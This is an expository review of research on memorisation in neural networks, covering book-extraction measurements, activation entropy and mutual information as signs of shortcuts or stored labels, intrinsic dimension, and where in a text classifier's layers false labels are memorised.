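Each factor is the probability of the correct token given all the tokens before it. They counted a passage as extracted if p was at least 0.1%, which still requires an average probability of about 87% per token. Most of the 14 models they tested, all with public weights, had not memorised most of the 200 books. But Llama 3.1 70B, a large model from Meta, had memorised *1984* and the first Harry Potter book almost entirely. Cooper and colleagues obtained a nearly perfect copy of the Harry Potter book starting from a few opening words.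 *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) reports that a commercial system can also produce near-verbatim copies of whole books.

Researchers have also returned to planting texts, now on a larger scale. *Hubble* (2025) presents a suite of open models whose developers inserted many kinds of text into the training data and controlled how often and when each text appeared. Researchers can use these models to check a new measure of memorisation against a known history of exposure, which they can rarely do with ordinary training data.

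### What the outputs leave open

A model that produces a training text may have recalled it or worked it out. Morris and colleagues point out that a model can answer a sum correctly without having seen it before. Some researchers try to exclude such cases by restricting the prompt. *Beyond the Black Box* (Gan, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes a measure that counts a string as memorised only if a much shorter prompt produces it. But "What is 2 to the power of 100?" is shorter than its 31-digit answer, and a model that can do the arithmetic can produce that answer without having memorised it.

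In their 2022 study, Carlini and colleagues estimated how often a model can complete passages it hasn't trained on by giving the same prompts to GPT-2, which had trained on a different collection. GPT-2 completed about 6% of the passages correctly, mostly number series, repeated tokens and common phrases, while a model of similar size that had trained on them completed 40%. Guessing therefore can't explain most of the trained model's successes, but these overall rates don't show how it produced any particular passage. There is little doubt about long passages of distinctive prose. Hartmann and colleagues consider it unlikely that a model could produce those, or a social security number, by reasoning.

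A failed extraction is harder to interpret, because the text may still be in the weights. Hartmann and colleagues note that a filter that blocks memorised passages from reaching the user doesn't change the weights. Even without a filter, the result depends heavily on the prompt. Carlini and colleagues could extract 33% of a sample rich in repeated passages from a 6-billion-parameter model with 50-token prompts, and 65% with 450-token prompts. Some of that increase may not be due to memorisation, because a longer prompt also makes the continuation easier to guess. But a test with short prompts would probably have missed a lot of stored text. Hidden states might reveal some of it, and Dai and colleagues try to measure what these states contain separately from what the model uses in its output.

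The pass-or-fail threshold can also make results hard to reproduce. In *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) repeated the 32-token test on sequences from the list that Biderman and colleagues had published of everything their models had memorised. About 10 to 20% of the sampled sequences failed. The sample had only 64 of these sequences per model, or roughly 6 to 13 failures each, so the percentages are imprecise. Any failures are surprising, though, because greedy decoding involves no randomness and the models had not changed.

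Only a small fraction of the tokens came out differently, and Eichin and colleagues thought the likely cause was small numerical differences across computers and software. If two tokens are almost equally probable, a rounding difference can decide which ranks first. One wrong token in 32 is enough to fail the test, and the model then continues from that token, which may make later tokens wrong too. Eichin and colleagues did not think this damaged their analysis, but it made them doubt that strict 32-extractability is a robust definition.

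Looser measures only partly avoid the problem. Eichin and colleagues also counted individual tokens. Early in training, at step 10,000, one of the models already predicted over 80% of the tokens in the memorised sequences, although many of those sequences did not yet pass the strict test. But it also predicted a little over half as many in comparison sequences that it never came to memorise. A token count is less fragile, but it includes much ordinary prediction. The probability that Cooper and colleagues use changes smoothly, but they still need a cutoff. With their cutoff of 0.1%, a 50-token passage counts as extracted if the model gives every token a probability of 88%, but not if the probability is 86%. They add that passages near the cutoff can often be extracted almost word for word at the first attempt, so requiring an exact match can understate the risk.

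These are good reasons to look inside the model, but internal measures have two limitations. They require the weights, which are not available for most of the strongest systems. They also require examples already sorted into memorised and not memorised, and in language models researchers have usually sorted them by outputs. Chen and colleagues examined layers and attention heads in their 20 models, but they first divided the sequences by the 32-token score, and they judged a head important if switching it off changed the generated text. If rounding wrongly placed a tenth of the sequences on a list of memorised text, an internal measure that matched the list perfectly would reproduce those errors.

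Researchers can avoid some of this by sorting texts by whether they were in the training data, as Dai and colleagues do, but a model may retain little of a text it was trained on. The problem is smaller in classifiers trained on shuffled labels, where the experimenter can sort the examples without using the network's outputs.

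## Activation diversity as a sign of memorisation (2022–2026)

In 2022, Bansal and colleagues tested whether memorising changes how varied a network's activations are, rather than looking for the layers or neurons that hold a memorised label. If memorising does change this variety, a researcher could compare networks on ordinary unlabelled inputs, without building a special test set for every shortcut the networks might have learned.

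They introduced the idea with a two-layer network that learns to separate two concentric circles of points. Normally it has to learn a circular boundary. In one variant, each point also came with a plus or minus sign that matched its label, so the network could ignore the point's position. In another, they shuffled the labels, so the network could only memorise the points one by one. When the network could use the signs, its neurons had similar activations, which varied little between points. With shuffled labels, the activations varied much more between points and differed more from neuron to neuron.

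### Entropy and mutual information

The first measure, entropy, describes how much a single neuron varies. The researcher runs the network on a set of inputs, records the neuron's activation for each, divides the range of activations into bins and works out the share p of inputs in each bin. The entropy is then a sum over the bins:

H = Σ p × log₂(1/p)

It is zero if every input falls into the same bin, and highest if the inputs are spread evenly over all of them. The second measure, mutual information, describes how much the activation of neuron A reveals about that of neuron B:

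I(A; B) = H(A) + H(B) − H(A, B)

Here H(A, B) is the entropy of the pair, computed by counting each combination of an A bin and a B bin as a separate bin.

Suppose two neurons, A and B, respond only to whether a film review contains "good" or "awful", and their activations are sorted into four bins. Across 16 reviews, both activations fall into bin 4 on the eight with "good" and into bin 1 on the eight with "awful". Each neuron then has an entropy of ½ × log₂ 2 + ½ × log₂ 2 = 1 bit. The pair also has an entropy of 1 bit, because only two combinations of bins occur, each half the time. The mutual information is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 bit, so A's bin determines B's.

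Now suppose neuron C's activation falls into each of the four bins for four reviews, as does neuron D's, and each of the 16 combinations of bins occurs once. Each neuron has an entropy of 2 bits, and the pair has an entropy of 4 bits. The mutual information is therefore 2 + 2 − 4 = 0, which means that knowing C's bin doesn't help predict D's.

Such estimates depend on the bins and on the number of inputs. If the bins are so narrow that each of the 16 reviews gets its own, every neuron has an entropy of 4 bits and so does every pair. Any two neurons then appear to share 4 bits, even if they are unrelated. Having too few inputs also limits entropy, since 16 reviews can never yield more than 4 bits. Even with only four bins, 16 randomly chosen reviews would rarely fill every combination exactly once, so the estimate for two unrelated neurons would nearly always be above zero.

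To compute entropy, Bansal and colleagues usually divided each neuron's range of activations into 100 bins of equal width. Their shuffled-label tests used 10,000 images or 5,000 reviews, so sample size is not a major concern. However, bins of equal width are sensitive to outliers. If a neuron's activations lie between 0 and 1 on every input except one, where the activation is 100, each bin is one unit wide and nearly all the inputs fall in the first. The entropy is then close to zero, however varied the other activations are.

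For mutual information they avoided bins and used an estimator based on nearest neighbours. It treats each input as a point, with neuron A's activation on one axis and neuron B's on the other, and finds the distance from each point to its k-th nearest neighbour. It then counts the inputs that lie within that distance on A's axis alone (n_A) and on B's axis alone (n_B):

I(A; B) = ψ(k) + ψ(number of inputs) − average of [ψ(n_A) + ψ(n_B)]

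The function ψ grows roughly like a logarithm. If the neurons are closely related, inputs that are close on one axis are also close on the other, so both counts stay small and the mutual information is high. If the neurons are unrelated, many inputs are close on one axis only, so the counts are large and the mutual information is near zero.

Bansal and colleagues estimated how much information whole groups of neurons share by comparing neurons only in pairs, which can miss some of it. Suppose neurons A and B are each on half the time, independently of each other, and neuron C is on whenever exactly one of them is. Any two of these neurons together determine the third, but comparing them in pairs would show no shared information.

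### Opposite predictions for shortcuts and stored labels

Bansal and colleagues drew two hypotheses from the circles. A network that relies on a shortcut should have low entropy and high mutual information, like neurons A and B, while one that has stored individual labels should have high entropy and low mutual information, like C and D. A network that has learned the intended rule should fall between the two. They suggest that complexity may be one reason for these differences, because a function that encodes many separate examples has to be more complicated than one that picks up a single cue.

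The shortcut hypothesis is that neurons in a network with a shortcut vary little (low entropy) and vary together (high mutual information). Neither property implies the other. When both measures use bins, the mutual information between two neurons can't exceed the entropy of the less varied one, so low entropy tends to limit mutual information. A network whose neurons hardly reacted to anything would have low entropy and low mutual information.

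### Tests with artificial shortcuts

In Colored MNIST, the network sorts handwritten digits into two groups, 0 to 4 and 5 to 9. Bansal and colleagues coloured the first group green and the second red in a fraction α of the 50,000 training images, with α set to 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. The colours of the other images were presumably random, since reversed colours would have been an equally good shortcut. They trained a three-layer MLP with 232,000 parameters at each setting and tested it on images where colour did not predict the label. As α rose, accuracy on those images fell, mutual information between neurons rose, and the entropy of the neurons in all three layers fell, most sharply at α = 1.

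They ran a similar test on film reviews. They collected about 6,000 reviews that contained either a positive adjective from a list of five ("good", "great", "wonderful", "excellent", "best") or a negative one from a second list, but not both. In about 67% of them, the adjective already matched the verdict. In the others, they changed a growing share of the labels to match the adjective, until at α = 1 the adjective determined every label. They fine-tuned DistilBERT, a smaller relative of BERT with 66 million parameters and six layers, on each version. The results went the same way as for the digits, but entropy changed mainly in the last two layers. Bansal and colleagues think fine-tuning may store shortcuts mostly in the later layers, since all the networks started from the same pre-trained weights.

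The intermediate settings of this test probably mix two kinds of memorisation. At α = 0.5, half of the reviews whose adjective conflicts with the verdict are labelled by the adjective and half by the verdict. If the researchers chose which labels to change at random, no rule separates the two halves, so a network that fits them all must memorise some individually. Under the hypotheses, this memorisation should raise entropy, while learning the shortcut should lower it. This might partly explain why entropy fell most sharply at α = 1, where there were no exceptions left to memorise.

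### Tests with shuffled labels

To study example-level memorisation, Bansal and colleagues shuffled a fraction β of the training labels, again in five steps from 0 to 1. They trained a three-layer MLP on MNIST for 200 epochs and fine-tuned DistilBERT on 25,000 IMDb film reviews for 20 epochs. They recorded activations on ordinary validation examples, so any change they found was general to the network and not a reaction to the memorised examples.

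In the MNIST network, entropy was clearly higher at β = 0.25 than at zero, and in the second and third layers it kept rising with β. Mutual information dropped as soon as Bansal and colleagues shuffled any labels. In DistilBERT, entropy stayed about the same with little or no shuffling and rose only at high values of β, while mutual information fell gradually. They suspect that pre-training made DistilBERT less sensitive to false labels, so that it still learned about sentiment when some were present.

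Shuffling also makes a smaller share of labels false in the film reviews than in the digits. A shuffled review has about an even chance of getting its old label back, because there are only two labels. At β = 0.25, about 12% of the reviews have false labels, compared with about 22% of the digits, so DistilBERT had less to memorise at the same setting.

Bansal and colleagues took the drop in validation accuracy as confirmation that the networks had memorised more. But validation accuracy would also drop if a network failed to fit the shuffled labels at all, and only training accuracy can distinguish the two cases. Memorisation is the more likely explanation, at least for the MLP, because networks fitted random labels easily in the earlier image studies.

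### Shortcuts that arise by themselves

In Bias-in-Bios, a dataset of about 400,000 short biographies, the task is to predict a person's occupation. Most of the professors are men, for instance, so a network can use gender as a shortcut. Bansal and colleagues analysed networks based on RoBERTa-base, a 12-layer relative of BERT. Other researchers had trained these networks on the original biographies, on versions without pronouns and other signs of gender, and on versions balanced between men and women. Nobody had set the strength of the shortcut, so Bansal and colleagues estimated it with a probe that measures how easily gender can be recovered from the hidden states.

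The network trained on the original biographies had the lowest entropy in its last layer, as predicted, but entropy showed no consistent pattern among the other networks. Mutual information did better, separating the networks trained with signs of gender from those trained without them, and it was higher where the probe recovered gender more easily. This is weaker evidence of a shortcut than the accuracy tests provide because, as Belinkov had pointed out the year before, a network does not necessarily use information that a probe can find.

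The last test used photographs of six kinds of animal from a dataset called NICO++. Bansal and colleagues trained ResNet-18, an image classifier with 11 million parameters, separately on two sets of these photographs. The unbalanced set paired each animal with a different setting, such as bears with grass and dogs with water, while the balanced set showed every animal equally often in all of these settings. Both sets also included settings specific to one animal. The network trained on the unbalanced set had lower entropy in all four blocks of layers and more pairs of neurons with high mutual information. Both results agree with the hypothesis, but the comparison involves only two training sets.

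### Ranking models

Bansal and colleagues then asked whether the measures could help somebody choose between models. They ranked the models by average entropy and by average mutual information, and compared these rankings with the one from a labelled test. Kendall's τ expresses the agreement:

τ = (pairs of models in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

τ is 1 if the two rankings are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. The baseline rankings use norms, which summarise how large a network's weights are. The table gives the simplest, the 2-norm. The number of models in each ranking can be inferred from the training settings and the values of τ.

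| Test and yardstick | Models | τ, entropy | τ, mutual information | τ, 2-norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST, accuracy | 5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | −0.20 |
| Sentiment adjectives, accuracy | 5 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.00 |
| Shuffled MNIST, accuracy | 5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Shuffled IMDb, accuracy | 5 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Bias-in-Bios, ease of recovering gender | 6 | 0.47 | 0.60 | 0.33 |
| Bias-in-Bios, gap in true positive rate | 6 | 0.20 | 0.07 | 0.60 |
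| Bias-in-Bios, sufficiency gap | 6 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.87 |

Each ranking covers only five models, which make ten pairs, so a τ of 0.80 means that one pair is out of order and 0.60 means that two are. A random ordering would have a τ of at least 0.80 about 4% of the time and at least 0.60 about 12% of the time. The models in the first four rows also differ by large steps in the share of labels that were shuffled, from none to all, whereas a developer usually has to choose between models that are much more alike.

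The values for Bias-in-Bios are all multiples of 1/15, which suggests six models and 15 pairs, although the study lists computing requirements for only five training configurations. Mutual information put 12 of the 15 pairs in the same order as the gender probe. It agreed on only 8 pairs with the gap in true positive rate, which measures how much more often the classifier recognises an occupation for one gender than for the other. Half of all random orderings would do at least as well. This gap is closer than the probe to the harm that a gender shortcut would cause. Agreement was also weak with the sufficiency gap, which reflects how much the reliability of the classifier's predictions differs between men and women. Mutual information may therefore be a fair guide to how much gender information a network contains, but there is little sign here that it measures how much the network relies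 on that information.

The 2-norm matched the Bias-in-Bios gaps and the shuffled IMDb reviews better than entropy or mutual information did, but it was useless for the artificial shortcuts. Another norm gave a perfect ranking on shuffled MNIST and a perfectly reversed one on shuffled IMDb. Bansal and colleagues stress that entropy and mutual information, by contrast, had a positive τ in every test.

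They also checked whether the two measures were just another way of measuring complexity. On shuffled MNIST, both correlated almost perfectly with the norms (0.94 to 1), while on Colored MNIST the correlations were only 0.14 to 0.58. Activation diversity may therefore add little to what the weights already show about stored labels. The study's result on shortcuts is more distinctive.

### How far the claim carries

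The measures have no absolute threshold, so an average entropy of 3 bits does not by itself show whether a network has memorised anything. Bansal and colleagues say that even to compare two models, a user must know either that one of them generalises well or which kind of memorisation to expect. For example, if one film-review classifier has an average entropy of 3 bits and another has 4, the second is probably better when the danger is a shortcut, but the first is probably better when the danger is false labels.

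A network can also do both at once, like the one in Bayat and colleagues' cow and camel example, which learns the background and then memorises the exceptions. The two effects might partly cancel out, making the network look as if it generalises. The artificial tests induced only one of the two at a time, except perhaps at the intermediate settings of the adjective test, so they don't show how the measures would behave in such a case.

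A more basic difficulty is that a cue counts as a shortcut only because it fails on some other data. If the real task were to tell green digits from red ones, the network trained at α = 1 would be generalising perfectly, and its neurons would have the same low entropy. Low diversity may indicate that a network uses a simple rule, but it can't show whether that rule is the right one. Checking that still requires identifying the cue or testing the network on data where the cue fails.

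Entropy values are not comparable between networks of different capacity either. When Bansal and colleagues trained MLPs with one to four layers, the predicted trend held at each depth, but the values lay in different ranges. Neurons also vary widely within a single network. The researchers warn that two models could be hard to distinguish if they differ only modestly in memorisation, for example by 0.5 in α, which is half the scale.

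The measures can only rank whole models by how much they memorise. Each is an average over neurons and inputs, so it can't be used to identify a particular review as memorised. Bansal and colleagues suggest computing versions for single inputs to detect those unlike the training data, but they did not try this. They also did not intervene on the activations, so their results show that diversity changes along with memorisation but don't establish that the network uses the more varied activations to recall anything.

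### Entropy in models that generate text

Bansal and colleagues studied only classifiers, the largest with 123 million parameters, and said that larger networks needed more research. No published study appears to have repeated their measurements of neurons' entropy and mutual information on a large generative model. Prashanth, Deng and colleagues (2024) mention the finding about stored examples in *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect* but state that they did not test it.

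The link between activation diversity and memorisation may be hard to replicate in generative models. The smallest share of labels that Bansal and colleagues shuffled was a quarter, and in DistilBERT the smaller shares barely changed entropy. A generative model reproduces only a small part of its training text word for word, so the effect on the average neuron could be too small to detect.

Text memorised verbatim also comes in several kinds. Prashanth and colleagues divided the passages memorised by the Pythia models, an open family that ranges from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, into three groups. Recitation covers passages with at least six duplicates in the training data, reconstruction covers those that follow a simple repeating or counting pattern, and recollection covers everything else. Recollection made up 4.49% of the memorised passages in the smallest model and 11.34% in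 the largest. A model could continue a counting pattern by rule without ever having seen the passage, so there is no particular reason to expect the varied activations of a network that stores individual labels.

Later studies have used entropy in generative models, but not to measure activation diversity. Chen, Han and Miyao (2024), in *A Multi-Perspective Analysis of Memorization in Large Language Models*, prompted Pythia models with 32 tokens of training text and computed the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities. This entropy is near zero when the model gives one token nearly all the probability. They averaged it at each position over 10,000 memorised passages, 10,000 unmemorised ones and 10,000 that the model got half right.

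Entropy was lower for memorised passages, and it fell further when the model began to generate the continuation. For unmemorised passages it rose at that point. For half-memorised passages it fell at first and then rose around the middle, about where the model stopped matching the original. Memorisation was therefore associated with low entropy in this study, although Bansal and colleagues had found high entropy when labels were memorised. The results are compatible because entropy here measures how uncertain the model's next-token prediction is, while in Bansal and colleagues' study it measures how much a neuron's activation varies from input to input. A model could assign high probability to every token in a memorised passage while its neurons varied a great deal between passages.

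A model is also confident when the next word is easy to guess, so the drop in entropy is not specific to memorisation. Chen and colleagues found that the first token of an unmemorised continuation was typically much less common than the token before it, while in memorised passages it was slightly more common. Some of the jump in entropy may occur only because rare words are harder to predict.

Chen and colleagues also looked at the hidden states in the last layer while the model generated text. Passages with similar memorisation scores lay close together, and the distances between the groups grew with model size, which they attribute to the larger models' longer vectors. They take the closeness of highly memorised passages as evidence that the model also memorises text in paraphrase, since some passages that narrowly fail an exact match may differ in only a few words.

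But memorised and unmemorised passages may also differ in subject matter. In a 2026 comparison of 20 models, Chen and colleagues found that about three-quarters of the passages memorised by three Pythia models were code or similarly structured text. Differences in hidden states between memorised and unmemorised passages might therefore partly reflect the difference between code and prose. The study used methods such as adding noise and switching off attention heads, and did not measure the diversity of neurons.

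In the 2024 study they then trained a small transformer to predict, for each generated token, whether it matched the training text. It was right for 77% to 82% of tokens, whereas always answering "memorised" would have been right for 51% to 53%. Unlike Bansal and colleagues' measures, it makes predictions about individual passages. It was right about every token in at most 10.9% of 16-token continuations and about 5% to 6% of 64-token ones, and most of those were passages that the language model had hardly memorised. The predictor received the entropy and the token frequencies as well as the hidden states, so these figures don't show how much the hidden states contributed.

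In *Entropy-Lens*, Ali, Caso and colleagues (2025) computed the same kind of entropy at every layer. They applied the model's final decoding step to each layer's hidden states to get provisional next-token probabilities. Across 12 models with 100 million to 9 billion parameters, the entropy profiles grouped by family rather than size. In GPT models, entropy started high and fell gradually, while in Llama models it started low, rose to a long plateau and fell only near the end. Within a family, large and small models had similar profiles once Ali and colleagues expressed depth as a fraction of the total.

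Their study suggests that a raw difference in entropy between a GPT and a Llama model could easily come from the architecture or training, although it did not examine memorisation or measure the entropy of neurons. Within a model family, adjusting for depth might remove some of the difference due to size, but it is unknown whether this would also work for the entropy of neurons.

### Intrinsic dimension

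Another measure of variety is intrinsic dimension, which Ansuini and colleagues had estimated for image classifiers. Arnold (2025), in *Memorization in Language Models through the Lens of Intrinsic Dimension*, applied the same nearest-neighbour method to text, treating the tokens of each passage as a set of points. A passage from a website's privacy policy had a dimension of 2.08, and a description of hippos, crocodiles and a small lakeside town had one of 9.07.

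Arnold sampled 1,000 sequences of equal length from the Pile and grouped them by how many exact copies the training data contained. Arnold then tested whether four GPT-Neo models, with about 0.1 to 6 billion parameters, could complete the sequences word for word.

| Copies in the training data | Relation between dimension and memorisation |
|---|---|
| 1 to 9 | Models of every size memorised texts with a higher dimension less often |
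| 10 to 99 | The same for large models, but weaker; slightly reversed for small ones |
| 100 to 999 | Almost none |

Complexity therefore seems to matter mainly for texts that the model has seen only a few times. This broadly fits earlier work, which Duan, Khona and colleagues describe as identifying sequence complexity and repetition as the main drivers of memorisation. The reversal in small models is harder to interpret. Arnold plotted each trend as averages over 25 groups of texts. If the sample was split evenly between the three bands, each average covers only about 13 texts, so a slight slope is weak evidence of a trend.

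Near-duplicates could also explain some of the main result. Arnold counted only exact duplicates and acknowledges that near-duplicates account for most memorised text in large collections. A privacy policy that occurs once may have thousands of near-duplicates on other websites, while the description of the lakeside town probably has none. Simple text might then look easier to memorise partly because the model has seen more versions of it than Arnold counted.

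Arnold computed the dimensions from the hidden states of BERT rather than GPT-Neo, so they describe the text and not how GPT-Neo stores it. The finding that less complex texts are easier to memorise therefore doesn't contradict Bansal and colleagues, who found more varied activations in networks that had memorised.

*Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* (2025) estimates the intrinsic dimension of hidden states across the layers of language models. The hidden states were vectors of 768 to 4,096 numbers, but their intrinsic dimension was mostly between 5 and 38. Llama models with a lower dimension in the last layer had higher accuracy on test questions, and the paper calls last-layer dimension "a weak proxy" for generalisation. This agrees with Ansuini and colleagues' results. But a model can also raise its accuracy by memorising the answers.

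## Memorisation spread over the layers of text classifiers (2024)

Activation diversity is an average over a whole network, so it doesn't show how deep in the network a memorised label is stored. Dankers and Titov repeated the image experiment with language models to test whether the late-layer hypothesis from image classification also holds for text. They gave some training examples false labels, trained the models until they had memorised them, and looked for the layers responsible. The word "first" in the title of their study, *Generalisation First, Memorisation Second?*, refers to depth in the network, not to time.

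### Twelve tasks with false labels

The twelve datasets fall into four groups:

| Group | Datasets |
|---|---|
| Language understanding | WiC (does a word have the same sense in two sentences?), RTE (does one text follow from another?), MRPC (are two sentences paraphrases?), CoLA (is a sentence grammatical?), BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage) |
| Sentiment | SST-2 and SST-5 (film reviews with two or five grades), Emotion (six emotions in tweets) |
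| Hate speech | Stormfront (hateful or not), ImplicitHate (seven categories) |
| Topic | Reuters (eight news topics), TREC (six types of question, such as those about people or places) |

The training sets range from about 2,500 examples for RTE to 16,000 for Emotion. In each set, Dankers and Titov replaced 15% of the labels with a different label chosen at random. Every noisy example therefore had a false label, whereas shuffling can leave some labels correct.

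The researchers used four pre-trained models: BERT-base, OPT-125m, Pythia-160m and GPT-Neo-125m. Each has 12 layers and about 85 million parameters, not counting the input embeddings, which are the vectors that represent individual tokens. They turned each model into a classifier by adding a final step that converts the last layer's hidden state for one token into a label, then trained the model for 50 epochs. They froze the embeddings so the model could not store anything in them. They also trained a twin of each classifier on the original labels, using the same random seed so that both started from the same weights and saw the examples in the same order.

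### Four ways to look for the layers

Dankers and Titov used layer retraining, a test that Maini and colleagues had used on images. They reset layers to their pre-trained weights instead of untrained ones, then retrained them on clean examples for five epochs. They tested groups of neighbouring layers as well as single ones, and measured the memorisation error, the share of noisy examples that no longer receive their false label. As in the image experiments, a low error shows that the network doesn't need what the reset layers had stored, but a high error doesn't prove that those layers were essential.

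Layer swapping replaces layers with those of the twin instead of retraining them. A swap is informative only if the model still labels the clean examples correctly, and it nearly always did, with an average error of 0.3%. But the twin was trained on the same texts with their true labels, so its layers may push a noisy example towards its true label as well as remove what produced the false one. Retraining is the stricter test because the retrained layers have not seen the noisy examples.

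*Memorisation meets compositionality in natural language processing* (Dankers, 2025), a doctoral thesis that covers the study at greater length, reports an error of 0.2% on the clean examples used for retraining and 7.6% on clean examples held out from it. The higher error on the held-out examples may mean that the retrained layers were worse, but the original network may also have memorised some of those examples' correct labels.

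Dankers and Titov computed forgetting gradients by taking the gradients of the error on the noisy examples when accuracy first passed 99.3% during training, and adding up their sizes in each layer. A large total means that small changes to a layer would quickly disturb the false labels, but it doesn't prove that the layer stores them. In BERT, the raw gradients also exaggerated the importance of the later layers, so they subtracted the gradients for clean examples and scaled the result by the gradients of a frozen model.

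Finally, they trained a probe at each layer to tell noisy examples from clean ones. They scored each layer by how much its probe improved on the probe one layer below. A large improvement means the layer made the difference easier to read from the hidden states, but the information may already have been there in a form the simple probe could not use.

### A test with a known answer

Dankers and Titov then tested the methods on networks in which they knew which layers stored the false labels. They trained each network on two tasks at once. Training on the first task, RTE, could change all 12 layers, but training on the second, which had the false labels, could change only two: layers 1 and 2, 6 and 7, or 11 and 12. A method was correct if the layer it ranked highest was one of those two. A random guess would be correct one time in six.

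Swapping and retraining found the correct pair of layers almost every time. Gradients and probing found it only a little over 60% of the time, and for Pythia, gradients did barely better than guessing. Dankers and Titov warn against expecting such high accuracy in ordinary networks. The test confined memorisation to whole layers, which suits methods that replace whole layers. In an ordinary network, training can spread a memorised label over parts of many layers, in which case no pair is correct.

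### No single layer holds the false labels

In the main experiment, all the layers could change. In most of the 48 combinations of four models and twelve tasks, replacing even the most influential single layer produced a memorisation error below 15%. This was true of both swapping and retraining, and agrees with what Maini and colleagues found in images.

Replacing several layers had much more effect. The thesis gives detailed results for OPT-125m on RTE and SST-2, the film reviews with two grades. Some of them appear below as fractions of the error that results from replacing all 12 layers:

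| Task and method | Layers 1–6 replaced | Layers 7–12 replaced |
|---|---|---|
| RTE, swapping | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| RTE, retraining | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| SST-2, swapping | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| SST-2, retraining | 0.9 | 0.3 |

The lower half mattered more in every row. Retraining the top six layers on RTE removed almost none of the false labels, so the late layers alone did not store the exceptions. Undoing the memorisation completely on these two tasks took retraining seven to ten layers, even with the lowest layers included. When Dankers and Titov retrained the top ten layers on RTE, the error reached only half its maximum. Much of what distinguished the noisy examples must therefore already have been present in the output of the two lowest layers.

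On RTE, swapping had a larger effect than retraining, as expected if the twin's layers had learned the true labels of the noisy examples. On SST-2, the two methods gave similar results. A classifier that has learned to recognise positive reviews can probably recover the true label from the text, so it matters less whether the new layers have seen that review.

### The centre of gravity

To compare tasks, Dankers and Titov first gave each layer a score. For swapping and retraining, this was the average memorisation error over all the groups of neighbouring layers that included it, from one layer to all twelve. They then divided the scores by their total, so that the resulting weights add up to 1, and computed a centre of gravity:

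centre of gravity = sum over layers of (weight of the layer × number of the layer)

Suppose a network has four layers with weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Its centre of gravity is 0.4 × 1 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.2 × 3 + 0.1 × 4 = 2.0. Equal weights would give 2.5, so the lower layers matter more for memorisation in this network. In a network with 12 layers, equal weights would give 6.5.

The centre of gravity compresses differences between layers because every layer's score includes the large groups, which contain nearly all the other layers too. In the rounded swapping results for OPT-125m on RTE, the first layer has an average error of about 0.75 and the last about 0.38, yet the centre of gravity is about 5.9, only 0.6 below the even value. For SST-2 it is about 6.1. A centre of gravity near 6 therefore does not mean that the network memorises in layer 6. The measure is useful for ranking tasks,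 though a small difference between two tasks may mean little.

Early layers generally mattered more than late ones for memorising false labels, most clearly in the language-understanding tasks. For sentiment, hate speech and topics, importance was spread more evenly or shifted towards deeper layers. This surprised Dankers and Titov, because researchers usually consider it harder to decide whether one text follows from another than to recognise a topic, and expect networks to handle harder tasks in higher layers. Earlier measurements on BERT had placed topic classification around layers 4 and 5 and a task like RTE around layer 11, the opposite of the order for false labels.

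The tasks ranked in largely the same order across models. The match was closest with layer retraining, where the rank correlation between pairs of models averaged 0.85 (1 would mean an identical order). When Dankers combined all four methods, the correlations ranged from 0.40 to 0.76, and the lowest ones all involved Pythia.

Agreement between methods also varied. The centres of gravity from swapping and retraining correlated at 0.97, but this is only modest corroboration because both methods replace layers. Gradients are a more independent check, and their correlation with swapping was 0.79. The correlation between probing and swapping was 0.55.

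Probing also placed memorisation deeper than the two replacement methods did. For some tasks, such as Emotion, the probes kept improving through all the layers, while for RTE they soon stopped. As with the images, the network may begin to process noisy and clean examples differently several layers before probes can easily separate them.

### How a noisy example drifts to its false label

Dankers and Titov wanted to see what happens to the noisy examples between the first layer and the last. They took two classes at a time, such as "positive" and "negative", and at each layer found the centroid of each class, which is the average of its hidden states. They drew a line through the two centroids and projected every example onto it. For a noisy example with hidden state h, the position on the line is

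position = (h − c_false) · (c_true − c_false) / |c_true − c_false|²

Here c_true is the centroid of the example's true class and c_false is the centroid of the class given by its false label. The position is 1 at c_true and 0 at c_false. Suppose the review "a wonderful film" has the false label "negative". If its position is 0.9 in layer 2, 0.6 in layer 5, 0.4 in layer 7 and 0.1 in layer 12, the network first represents it much like other positive reviews and gradually moves its representation close to those of negative reviews.

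The real noisy examples behaved in roughly this way. The two classes largely overlapped in layer 1 and were fully separate by layer 12, and in between the noisy examples moved gradually from one class to the other. The movement usually began in the lowest layers. It was more gradual in some cases than in others. For MRPC in Pythia, for instance, most of it took place within a few layers.

The same analysis helps explain why replacing the lower layers was more effective. When Dankers and Titov took the bottom six layers from the twin, the noisy examples stayed closer to their true class, on average, in all twelve tasks. In OPT-125m, taking the top six from the twin did the same for only four tasks: TREC, Reuters, Emotion and Stormfront. In the others, the noisy examples had moved too far by layer 6 for the twin's upper layers to bring them back.

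However, the lower layers could not memorise the false labels alone. With the twin's top six layers in place, the noisy examples did not necessarily move closer to the false class after layer 6, so the upper layers apparently have to learn to continue the movement. Dankers concludes that memorising a false label is a joint process, in which the lower layers change the hidden states and influence what the upper layers do with them.

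When the bottom six layers were replaced instead, the memorising network's upper layers still changed the hidden states of the noisy examples a little, though not enough to move them all the way to the false class. Those layers had kept some trace of what made the examples unusual. So if editing a few layers changes the output, that doesn't show that the network has lost the information. Dankers points out that this matters little for a film review with a flipped label but could matter a lot for somebody's phone number.

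The analysis reduces hidden states of 768 numbers to a position on a line. This position means little where the two centroids nearly coincide, as they did in Pythia's early layers for CoLA. Dankers and Titov offer the analysis as a way to explain their other results, not as a method of localisation. They checked it with two more sets of probes, one trained to predict the true labels and the other the false labels. For each task, they found the layer at which the false-label probes began to clearly outperform the true-label probes on noisy examples. The depth of this layer had a rank correlation of 0.84 with that of the crossing, the first layer at which the noisy examples are on average closer to the false class.

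### Tasks that generalise well are memorised deeper

The crossing came early for most language-understanding tasks and late for TREC and Reuters. To find out what distinguished the tasks, Dankers and Titov measured how well the models generalised on each. Using 30 random seeds, they trained models on a random half of the data, tested them on the other half, and counted the examples on which a model did better than chance when it had not trained on them. Across all models and tasks, this score had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the depth of the crossing. Within single models, the correlation ranged from 0.72 for Pythia to 0.94 for OPT-125m and GPT-Neo. The score's correlation with the centre of gravity was weaker, at 0.56. Accuracy on separate validation data gave similar results.

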